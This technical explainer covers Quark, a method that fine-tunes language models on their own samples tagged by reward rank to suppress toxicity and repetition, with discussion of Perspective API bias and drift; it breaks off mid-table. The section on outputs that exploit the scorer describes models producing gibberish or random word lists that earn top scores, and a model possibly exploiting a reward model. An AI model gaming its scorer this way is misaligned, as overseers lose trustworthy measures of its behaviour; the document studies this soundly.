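# Reinforced unlearning with reward-tagged training data: how Quark and related methods steer language models away from unwanted outputs

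## Background: rewards, unlearning by suppression, and the ideas the method combines

Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning) fine-tunes a language model to produce less of some unwanted kind of text. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Quark* and applied it to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to reduce toxicity, unwanted sentiment and repetition. The method needs a scorer, which is a program or model that gives each finished text a single number, higher for more wanted text. The language model generates samples, the scorer rates them, and the model is trained further on the samples, each preceded by a tag for how well it scored. Users of the trained model then supply the top tag to request high-scoring text.

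### What next-token training copies

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

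The model generates text by drawing a token, appending it and repeating. Training lowers the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over a large corpus. A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to this loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss therefore falls as the model's predictions approach the frequencies of the corpus, whether or not the sentences in it are wanted.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used an automatic scorer to measure toxicity in GPT-2's training corpus of web text, and it rated 4.3% of the documents toxic. They also found that further training on non-toxic documents made GPT-2's output clearly less toxic, while further training on toxic documents made it more toxic.

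Repetition is harder to explain as imitation, because people rarely repeat themselves. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) had a model always pick its most probable next token and found that 43% of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They attribute this to the training loss, which puts little weight on which token ranks first and is never computed on whole sequences that the model has written. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) instead blames decoding methods that always choose high-probability text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) lists other possible causes and treats the primary one as unsettled. Quark doesn't need to know the cause, because its scorer only has to count the repeats.

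### Why a score on a finished text gives no direct gradient

Gradient descent requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. This is easy for next-token training because every probability is a smooth function of the parameters. A toxicity detector, however, scores a finished text, which the model produces through a series of random draws. A small change to a parameter shifts the odds slightly, but the sampled text either stays the same or becomes a different text, so gradients can't be passed back from the score through the words. A single score for twenty tokens also doesn't show which of them made the text toxic.

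The average score over everything the model might write changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, can estimate the slope of this average from samples. The estimates are noisy, and Lu and colleagues object that the usual remedies add specialised tricks for stability and a second model, which often doubles the number of parameters to train. Quark avoids estimating the slope by making the score part of the model's input.

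### Two meanings of "unlearning"

In its older sense, machine unlearning means removing the influence of specific training data from a model. Given a training set D and a precisely specified subset F, called the forget set, the aim is to produce a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch on D without F. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for this sense. They imagine a developer who trained a model on mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must now remove them. If the model stops answering the questions in that dataset but still solves hard problems of the same broad kind, the traces may well still influence it.

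In its newer sense, unlearning means suppressing a behaviour so that it becomes rare in normal use, though the model may still be able to produce it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) draw much the same distinction in *SoK*, where they sort methods by whether the intention is to remove internal knowledge or to suppress its effects on behaviour. Quark is a suppression method. It has no forget set and instead targets whatever the scorer rates low, so there is no retrained model to compare it with. Lu and colleagues liken their kind of unlearning to model editing, "but for rewards rather than datapoints". From here on, "unlearning" refers only to suppression.

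A low rate of bad output on a fixed set of prompts is reasonable evidence that a model suppresses unwanted content, but weak evidence that the content has been deleted. Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which paraphrased questions, a little extra fine-tuning or quantization (storing the parameters at lower precision) brought back content that a model had supposedly forgotten. For deployed systems, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that tests of the model alone cannot establish removal across external memory and later updates.

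### The ancestor methods

Lu and colleagues say Quark draws on control codes, the Decision Transformer, and reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Unlikelihood training is both an alternative to Quark and an optional addition to it.

**Control codes.** In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text with a code in front of each passage, so that the model learned p(text | code) instead of p(text). Most codes named a source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. Product reviews could also carry their star rating, an early example of a quality tag. The general technique, called conditional training, is ordinary next-token training on text preceded by a tag that describes it.

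Tagging training data may achieve little on its own. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on web documents marked as toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic marker before each prompt. The share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell only from 0.48 to 0.44. Further training on non-toxic documents without markers lowered it to 0.23. Quark instead tags the model's own samples and collects new ones as the model improves.

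**Reward as an input.** Conventional reinforcement learning often predicts the reward that an action will bring. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed the reverse, taking the desired reward as an input and producing an action as the output. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a working algorithm. Suppose an agent's records show that in some state, action A earned 2 points in one step and action B earned 1. For that state, the records provide the training examples "to get 2 points in one step, do A" and "to get 1 point in one step, do B". Ordinary supervised learning can fit such examples, which avoids what *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the non-differentiable gap between action and reward.

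Srivastava and colleagues' algorithm first trains a model on episodes of random actions. It then generates new episodes with the model, given a target return (the total reward of an episode) between the average of the best past episodes and one standard deviation above it. It adds the new episodes to the stored ones and repeats the cycle.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the same principle with a language model's architecture. Their model reads a repeating sequence of desired return, state and action, and predicts each action. In one small demonstration, they trained it only on random walks through a graph, and it produced shortest paths when they asked for the highest return. Methods of this kind are called return-conditioned supervised learning. They train a model to imitate past actions given the reward those actions led to, then request a high reward.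 Whether the request succeeds depends on the data and on how random the environment is. The Decision Transformer learns from a fixed dataset, whereas Quark keeps gathering samples, so its training loop is closer to that of Srivastava and colleagues. Quark also treats a whole continuation as one action with one reward.

**PPO with a KL penalty.** Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is a standard reinforcement learning method. Its distinguishing device, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, is to clip the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, so that a single update gains nothing from a large jump. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used PPO on GPT-2 with this reward:

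R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here r is the scorer's rating of output y for prompt x, π is the model in training, ρ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty in the second term. Without the penalty, training would drift towards incoherent text that happens to score well. The penalty also keeps the model's outputs close to the kind of text that the scorer can rate reliably.

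Averaged over the outputs of π, that logarithm is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)], summed over all tokens t

It is zero when P and Q agree. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "kind" and "awful". The original model (the frozen pretrained model from which fine-tuning starts) gives each a probability of 0.5, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms:

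- KL(original‖tuned) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51
- KL(tuned‖original) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The order matters more as the change becomes more extreme. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of "awful" to 0.01, the first figure rises to 1.61, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The second rises to 0.64 and cannot exceed 0.69. Ziegler and colleagues use the second order and Quark uses the first, so Quark's penalty is largest when fine-tuning nearly eliminates a token that the original model was likely to use.

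**Unlikelihood training.** Welleck and colleagues added a term, −log(1 − p(c)), to the usual loss for each token c that the model should avoid. The term equals 2.30 when p(c) = 0.9 and 0.11 when p(c) = 0.1. It is a smooth function of the probability, so training doesn't require reinforcement learning. However, the method needs to be told which tokens to penalize. For repetition, a short program can list the tokens that already occur in the context or that complete a repeated n-gram. Toxicity is often a property of a whole sentence, and a scorer that returns one number for the sentence doesn't identify which tokens to penalize.

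### RealToxicityPrompts and the usual measures

Most of the toxicity results for Quark and competing methods come from one benchmark. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. About 77,000 of the prompts are non-toxic by themselves, and these are the interesting ones because they represent users who have done nothing to invite abuse.

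The standard protocol comes from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, who were testing a way of steering a model with two smaller ones. They drew 10,000 non-toxic prompts and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.9. Lu and colleagues reuse the same prompts and these four measures:

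- Average maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more.
- Perplexity stands in for fluency. A larger model, GPT-2 XL, reads the output, and perplexity is the exponential of its average loss per token. A value of 12 means that the larger model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 12 tokens.
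- Distinct n-grams stand in for diversity: the number of different n-grams divided by the length of the text. "Good dog good dog good dog" has two different word pairs in six words, or 0.33.

Unmodified GPT-2 has an average maximum toxicity of 0.527 and a toxicity probability of 0.520. The second figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, so it can be high even when few continuations are. If every continuation had the same independent 2.9% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 0.52. Perplexity has to be read alongside the diversity measure, because dull and repetitive text is easy to predict and so scores well. Perplexities from different papers may not share a scale. Liu and colleagues report 25.45 for GPT-2 and Lu and colleagues 11.31, although the figures for several rival methods are identical in the two papers.

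The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues interpret its score as the probability that a text is toxic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reject that interpretation because Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial mix of half toxic and half non-toxic text. They also point out that early versions rated "I am a gay man" as toxic.

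The worse problem for comparing methods is that Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Lu and colleagues scored their own text between January and May 2022 but copied the figures for every rival except PPO from Liu and colleagues, so their most reliable comparison is with PPO. Nobody will be able to repeat the measurements after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day.

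### The whole loop

Quark starts with a copy of the original model and a set of prompts. The copy generates a continuation for each prompt, the scorer rates it, and the prompt, continuation and score go into a data pool. Quark sorts the pool by score, divides it into K equal-sized bins and assigns each bin a reward tag, a special token that goes before the prompt. It then trains the copy to predict each continuation from the prompt and its bin's tag, with a KL penalty that keeps the copy close to the original model. Next, the copy generates new continuations using the highest-scoring bin's tag. Quark adds these to the pool and repeats the sorting and training. After training, the highest-scoring bin's tag still goes before every prompt.

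## Scoring the samples and sorting them into tagged bins

Lu and colleagues used a different scorer for each behaviour they wanted to suppress. For toxicity they reversed the Perspective score, so that 1 means non-toxic and 0 means toxic. For sentiment they took an off-the-shelf classifier that gives positive text a score near 1 and negative text a score near 0. For repetition they used a formula:

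diversity(y) = u₂ × u₃ × u₄

Here uₙ is the number of different n-grams in the text y divided by the total number of n-grams. If each word counts as one token, "good dog good dog good dog" contains five pairs, four triples and three runs of four, but only two different n-grams of each length, so its score is 2/5 × 2/4 × 2/3, or 0.13. A text that never repeats a pair of tokens scores 1.

These scorers have little in common, but that doesn't matter, because Quark uses the scores only to put samples in order.

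### From scores to tags

Suppose K is 5 and the data pool holds ten samples, with rewards of 0.88, 0.07, 0.93, 0.52, 0.75, 0.96, 0.29, 0.82, 0.67 and 0.91. Quark sorts the samples from lowest to highest reward and splits them into five pairs. The samples at 0.07 and 0.29 form bin 1, and those at 0.93 and 0.96 form bin 5.

The model's vocabulary gains K new tokens, one for each bin. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The new tokens' embeddings have no meaning at first, and training adjusts them along with the model's other parameters.

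Quark then puts the tag token for each sample's bin in front of its prompt. Suppose the prompt "My neighbour is" led to "a fool whom everyone hates", which scored 0.07. The training text is tag 1, then the prompt, then the insult. If another sample continued the same prompt with "a retired nurse who grows tomatoes" and scored 0.96, its training text starts with tag 5. The insult stays in the training data, marked as an example of bad output. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the tag is part of the context for every token of the continuation.

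### Why ranks replace raw rewards

Sorting discards the size of the differences between the samples' rewards. In the example, 0.91 and 0.93 land in different bins although they are nearly equal, while 0.07 and 0.29 share one. But the bins also don't depend on the scorer's scale, so squaring every reward would leave each sample in the same bin.

Perspective's scores aren't true probabilities, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. This does no harm when sorting samples into bins, because a badly calibrated score can still rank texts correctly. Calibration does matter at evaluation, where the toxicity probability depends on a fixed threshold of 0.5.

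Sorting samples into bins by rank keeps the bins equal in size however the scores are distributed. Assigning a tag to each fixed range of scores, such as 0 to 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.5, can leave some tags with far fewer examples than others. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, started with equal numbers of sentences in each quarter of the toxicity scale. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored it with a later version of Perspective and found 48,600 sentences in the least toxic quarter and only 5,228 in the most toxic. With fixed-range tags, a model trained on the rescored data would see about nine times as many examples of the least toxic tag as of the most toxic.

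Ranking the samples also removes the need for the value function, a second model that PPO trains. A reward of 0.8 is high if the model usually earns 0.5 but low if it usually earns 0.9, so PPO uses the value function to predict the expected reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. Lu and colleagues instead bin the samples by rank, so each tag shows how a sample compares with the rest of the pool.

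Some evidence outside Quark suggests that coarse rewards can train better than exact ones. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, worried that raw classifier scores teach a model to "flatter the scoring pattern" of the classifier. They divided the rewards into quantile intervals and added random noise within each, which scrambled the order of rewards inside an interval but kept the intervals in order. In their sentiment experiments, raw scores gave worse control and less diverse text, and noise without the intervals made the results sensitive to the amount of noise. Their method rewards single tokens and doesn't condition the model on a tag, so it supports the general idea of coarse rewards more than Quark's particular use of them.

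### A tag's meaning shifts as the pool improves

Quark sorts the entire pool again in every round. Suppose the model has trained on the ten samples and then, given the best tag, has produced ten more, with rewards of 0.60, 0.78, 0.86, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The bins change as follows:

| Tag | Rewards in the first round | Rewards in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 0.07, 0.29 | 0.07, 0.29, 0.52, 0.60 |
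| 2 | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.75, 0.78, 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75, 0.82 | 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95 |
| 5 (best) | 0.93, 0.96 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 |

The sample that scored 0.93 has dropped from bin 5 to bin 4, although neither its text nor its score has changed. Tag 5 means "in the top fifth of everything so far", and the score needed to get in has risen from 0.93 to 0.96. The average reward in bin 1 has roughly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.37.

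In the toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell throughout training in every bin, including the worst. At any point in training, it also fell steadily from the worst bin to the best.

The tags therefore can't be used as an absolute scale. A user can't request a toxicity of 0.1, and tag 1 at the end of training is a poor guide to the worst text the original model could write. The tags also don't show when the model has improved enough, because Quark would still mark a fifth of the samples as the worst even if every sample in the pool scored above 0.98. But ranking keeps the best tag selective as the pool improves. A fixed tag for "reward above 0.9" would stop separating good samples from better ones once most of the pool had passed 0.9.

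### The number of bins

Lu and colleagues tried bin counts from 2 to 10 and chose 5 for toxicity and sentiment and 8 for repetition. On validation prompts for the toxicity task, using more bins reduced toxicity but slightly worsened language quality.

They explain that using more bins raises the average reward in the best one. For the first ten samples above, the best bin averages 0.90 with two bins and 0.945 with five. With ten bins, it is the single sample at 0.96. A more selective bin is also less typical of what the original model writes, so a model that imitates it strays further from its starting point. The best bin also holds fewer examples, five with two bins and one with ten.

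Lu and colleagues lacked the computing budget to repeat the paper's experiments, including this ablation, with enough random seeds for stable confidence intervals. The ablation's general direction is believable because there is a simple reason for it, but it can't show whether, for example, five bins work better than seven.

Li and colleagues found that the number of intervals had no significant effect on final performance, although very few or very many slowed convergence a little. This seems to contradict the finding, but the difference probably comes from what the intervals do. In their method, an interval only limits how far the noise can move a reward. The method doesn't prompt the model for output from the top interval, so using more intervals doesn't raise the standard of the text the model imitates.

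### Sorting across all prompts

Quark sorts the samples from all prompts together, which causes a problem when some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the model writes. Suppose prompt A's outputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and prompt B's score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With two bins, all of A's outputs get tag 1 and all of B's get tag 2. The tag then only identifies the prompt, which the model can already see, and doesn't show which of A's outputs were better. The model also never trains on prompt A with tag 2, which is the input it will receive when a user gives it prompt A and asks for the best output.

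Bayes' rule makes this precise. For a prompt x, an output y and a tag k:

p(y | x, k) = p(y | x) × p(k | x, y) / p(k | x)

The fraction is the factor by which the tag changes the probability of an output. For prompt A with tag 1, the numerator and denominator both equal 1, so the tag doesn't change the probability. With tag 2, both equal 0, so the fraction is undefined, and the model's output depends on how it generalises from other prompts.

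Real prompts overlap more than this. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, quote toxicity probabilities for GPT-2 of 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. About half of the non-toxic prompts lead to at least one toxic continuation in 25, so the scores for a single prompt often vary widely.

With partial overlap, the best tag changes output probabilities more for some prompts than for others. If 60% of a mild prompt's outputs fall in the best bin, the tag multiplies the probability of each of them by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If only 2% of a difficult prompt's outputs do, the factor is 50, but the model has very few examples of such outputs to learn from.

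Summarization seems to suffer more when samples from different prompts are sorted together. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) used Quark to train a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, scoring the summaries with a reward model trained on human preferences. They sorted each post's summaries separately and report that this was "crucial for training". Their results table includes only per-prompt bins, so it doesn't show how much difference the change made.

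Sorting samples into bins separately for each prompt requires many samples per prompt. In each round, Abadal Lloret and colleagues generated 96 summaries for each of 2,048 posts, nearly 200,000 in total, and trained on ten per post, two from each bin. Quark, as Lu and colleagues describe it, adds one sample per prompt per round, so in the early rounds each prompt would have too few samples to sort.

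More recent methods often compare outputs within a prompt too. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) gives the same reason, that a reward of 5.0 might be a spectacular success on a complex input and a mediocre result on an easy one. It calls ranks computed against a mixed history of prompts mathematically invalid, and instead ranks 25 outputs for the same input against each other. A widely used reinforcement learning method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), works similarly. As *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) describes it, GRPO subtracts the average reward for that prompt's outputs from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If prompt A's outputs average 0.25 and prompt B's average 0.75, both with a standard deviation of about 0.11, then A's output at 0.4 and B's at 0.9 both get a value of 1.34. GRPO keeps the relative distances between a prompt's outputs, whereas per-prompt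 bins keep only their order.

PPO's value function predicts the expected reward from the text so far, so it can also adjust for a difficult prompt. Global bins apply one standard to every sample in the pool, so they replace only part of what the value function does.

For toxicity, though, per-prompt bins have their own serious drawback, because they would give A's output at 0.4 the same tag as B's output at 0.9. If every continuation of some prompt is abusive, the mildest abuse gets the best tag, and the model learns to produce it when given that tag. Global bins avoid this as long as the pool contains enough better text. The choice between them depends on whether a given score means roughly the same thing for every prompt. That is more plausible for insults than for summaries, where the post may limit how well any summary can score.

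### Biased scores

Quark sorts samples into bins by rank, so an odd scoring scale doesn't affect the result. Ranking doesn't help when the scorer puts texts in the wrong order, which Perspective has a record of doing with text by and about minorities.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compared two versions of Perspective's toxicity model. The first performed badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and the fifth performed more evenly. Later studies collected by Hartmann and colleagues still found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs, while missing some hate directed at marginalised groups. Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, never documented who labelled the training data, so outsiders can measure these disparities but can't trace their cause.

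Methods that rely on such scorers pass the bias on to language models. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and tested the results on harmless tweets. One of them, PPLM, steers the model during generation with a toxicity classifier. It raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, meaning the model became much worse at predicting ordinary sentences about minorities. When crowdworkers compared continuations, the detoxified models did worse on prompts in African-American English than on equivalent prompts in White-aligned English, and tended to change the subject.

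Xu and colleagues trace the fault to the labelled data. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Toxic comments also frequently target minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the mere mention of a group with toxicity. Their experiments predate Quark, but the researchers expect the same bias in models that use control codes. Quark's reward tags are a kind of control code.

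Binning can magnify a small scoring error. Suppose a scorer wrongly takes 0.10 off the top sample because it mentions a minority. In the first pool of ten, the sample falls from 0.96 to 0.86 and moves down one bin. In the second pool, it falls from 0.99 to 0.89 and moves down two, because the scores near the top are now closer together. The model then generates new samples with the best tag, so fewer of them will mention that minority, and the next round starts from an already skewed pool.

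At low levels of toxicity, the scores may reflect mostly errors of this kind. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate the toxicity of text from a 1.4-billion-parameter model before and after several kinds of detoxification. The raters found the treated text less toxic, but after the strongest treatments, most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives. For one model, trained only on the least toxic 22% of its corpus, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might then make a model write less about gay people without making it more civil.

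Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases. In their human evaluation, raters judged Quark's output less toxic than unmodified GPT-2's, which is good evidence that the improvement is real. But the raters assessed toxicity, topic and fluency on randomly chosen prompts, so their answers can't show whether the model became worse at writing about particular groups or in particular dialects.

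### Outputs that exploit the scorer

A scorer may judge ordinary text well and still fail on text from a model that has adapted to it. The repetition formula is easy to exploit, since a list of random words with no repeated pair earns a perfect score. Binning removes the reward for tiny gains within a bin, but it is a weak defence because nonsense with a top score still goes into the best bin, and the model then learns to imitate it.

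Abadal Lloret and colleagues ran into this problem in their toxicity experiment, which used a variant of Quark with words as tags. They found the KL penalty important for preventing the model from scoring low on toxicity by writing gibberish. For summarization, they could drop the penalty without losing fluency. They suspect this is because the task was better defined and the model had already learned from human-written summaries.

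Their summarization results also give reason to be cautious about high reward scores. Quark averaged 3.52 on the reward model, ahead of PPO's 3.38, yet its win rate against PPO was only 36% when GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quark may have exploited the reward model. GPT-4 may also have favored PPO's summaries because they were about a third longer, as Abadal Lloret and colleagues note that it tends to prefer longer responses.

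Quark's toxicity experiment used Perspective both to rate every training sample and to produce the final toxicity figures, which makes it hard to detect whether the model exploited the scorer. Hartmann and colleagues criticise this circularity across the field because a model that learns a scorer's errors gets better evaluation scores as a result. Welbl and colleagues avoided it in one of their methods by filtering outputs with a separate classifier and reserving Perspective for the evaluation.

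Li and colleagues retrained Quark, apparently with their own classifier as the scorer, and measured the result with Perspective. The toxicity probability was 0.118, compared with 0.035 in the original paper. PPO's rose too, from 0.044 to 0.130. Part of the original success of both methods may therefore come from training on the measure used for grading. The comparison is loose, though, because the reruns may also have used different settings and a different version of Perspective.

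### A scorer that changes over time

Jigsaw updates Perspective without version numbers, and these updates can affect Quark's bins as well as comparisons between papers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, but 232 went the other way. The updates had therefore changed the order of some texts as well as the scale of the scores, and Quark's bins depend on that order.

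They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark of language models then about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, 13 models had new values and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The average maximum toxicity score for UDDIA, a detoxification method published only a few months earlier, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same text.

The same happened to Quark. Abadal Lloret and colleagues re-evaluated Lu and colleagues' trained model between September and November 2023, more than a year after the original scoring. Its average maximum toxicity had fallen from 0.196 to 0.148 and its toxicity probability from 0.035 to 0.018, although the model had received no further training. The drop of 0.048 in average maximum toxicity is more than twice the gap of 0.022 between Quark and PPO in the original paper.

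This affects one of the headline claims of Abadal Lloret and colleagues. They report that their variant reduces toxicity by 62% compared with PPO, which matches the average maximum toxicity scores of 0.082 for their variant and 0.218 for PPO. But PPO's score dates from 2022 and theirs from 2023. If PPO's score had fallen in the same proportion as Quark's, the reduction would be about 50%. Their comparison with the rescored Quark is fairer and shows a 45% reduction, but it covers only the RealToxicityPrompts test. On a second set of prompts, from a creative-writing dataset, Quark has the same average maximum toxicity in their table before and after rescoring, which suggests that they carried the old number over.

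A change of version could also disturb the training, because the data pool stores old scores next to new ones. If Perspective started giving lower toxicity scores halfway through a run, new samples would rank above equally toxic old ones and fill the best bin. Rescoring the whole pool would fix this, but it would take many more queries. The problem doesn't arise for the other two tasks, because anyone can keep a copy of the sentiment classifier and the repetition score is a formula.

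Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs, record the date of scoring and rescore older outputs before comparing methods. Perspective closes at the end of the year, so researchers have only a few weeks left to rescore older outputs with it. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and for higher quotas after February 2026 and offers no help with migration. Researchers have continued to use Perspective this year. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it to compare the toxicity of reasoning models with that of the models they were built from.

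Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts. Researchers can use the archive to check new classifiers against Perspective, but it doesn't include scores for the fresh samples that Quark generates in each round. The available replacements also have faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public competition data, and according to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic regardless of the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service can change without a change of name, much as Perspective did. Open models such as Llama Guard define harm by a written policy, so their results depend on who writes it. A downloaded classifier would stay the same throughout training, but it would sort the samples differently from Perspective, so the resulting model would differ from the one that Lu and colleagues tested.

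## The training loss: imitate each bin under its tag, stay close to the original model

After sorting the samples into bins, Quark trains the model on all of them with a loss that has two parts. One rewards the model for predicting each sample under that sample's own tag. The other is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Lu and colleagues write the two together as an objective for training to maximize:

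E[k from 1 to K] E[(x, y) from bin k] { log pθ(y | x, r_k) − β Σₜ KL( p₀(· | x, y<t) ‖ pθ(· | x, r_k, y<t) ) }

- E means an average. Training picks the bin number k uniformly, so every bin counts equally, and then picks a prompt x and continuation y from that bin.
- r_k is the reward tag of bin k.
- pθ is the model in training, and θ stands for its parameters. p₀ is the original model, whose parameters stay fixed.
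- y<t is the part of the continuation before position t, and the dot stands for every token that could come next.
- β sets the strength of the penalty. Lu and colleagues used 0.05 for toxicity and sentiment, and 0.01 for repetition.

The first term is conditional training. The second compares the predictions of pθ and the original model p₀ over the whole vocabulary at each position of the continuation. Only pθ is conditioned on the tag, so the penalty pulls it towards the same p₀ whichever tag it is given.

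To see how the terms trade off, suppose the only prompt is "My neighbour is" and the only possible continuations are the single words "kind", "fine" and "awful". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, and the scorer rates them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. With five bins and a large pool of samples from the original model, the best bin contains only "kind". The worst contains all the "awful" samples and an equal number of "fine" ones.

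Under the best tag, the model starts with a loss of −ln 0.20 = 1.61 and no penalty. Raising the probability of "kind" to 0.962 and shrinking those of the other two words in proportion cuts the first part of the loss to 0.04 and adds a penalty of 0.11, for a total of 0.145, the lowest possible. Raising it further to 0.99 increases the total to 0.169, because the penalty grows by more than the rest of the loss shrinks.

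### What an unrestricted model would learn

That value follows from the equation. Imagine a model flexible enough to set its probabilities separately in every context, where a context consists of the prompt, the tag and the continuation so far. Let q(v) be the share of the bin's samples in which token v comes next. On average, the context contributes this to the objective:

Σ q(v) log p(v) − β Σ p₀(v) log [p₀(v) / p(v)]

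The part of the penalty that contains only p₀ doesn't depend on the model in training. Leaving it out gives:

Σ [q(v) + β p₀(v)] log p(v)

The probabilities p(v) must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from one token to another can't raise the total, so the ratio of q(v) + β p₀(v) to p(v) must be the same for every token. The numerators add up to 1 + β, which must therefore be the ratio:

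p*(v) = [q(v) + β p₀(v)] / (1 + β)

The optimum is a weighted average of the bin's distribution and the original model's. With β = 0.05, the bin gets 95.2% of the weight and the original model 4.8%, as if training had mixed in one sample from the original model for every twenty from the bin.

"Awful" never occurs in the best bin, so its q is zero. Its probability falls to 0.05 × 0.10 / 1.05, or about 0.0048, which is 1/21 of its original value. Every token missing from the bin keeps the same fraction of its original probability. That fraction is 1/101 at β = 0.01 and 23% at β = 0.3, the largest value Lu and colleagues tried.

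A real model won't reach this optimum exactly. Long contexts almost never repeat, so a bin usually holds only one example of what comes next, and a model that followed the formula would give that token a probability of at least 0.95. A real model has to generalise from similar contexts, so q is better read as its estimate of what the bin's text would contain. The formula also doesn't cover contexts that are missing from the bin. If the model produces an insult under the best tag, neither the imitation term nor the penalty has trained it on how to continue from there.

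The floor can also disappear when the model generates text. In the example, "kind" alone passes the 0.9 cut-off for nucleus sampling, so the sampler would never draw "awful", even though it still has a probability of 0.0048.

### The target that reinforcement learning aims at

Standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a different optimum. For a fixed prompt, it maximizes the average reward minus a multiple of the divergence from the original model:

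Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / p₀(y)]

Let Z be the sum of p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and let π*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Since β log Z doesn't depend on π, the objective is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when π = π*. This optimum multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

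| Word | Score | Original model | Quark's optimum, best tag, β = 0.05 | Exponential reweighting, β = 0.05 | Exponential reweighting, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.962 | 0.940 | 0.290 |
| fine | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.681 |
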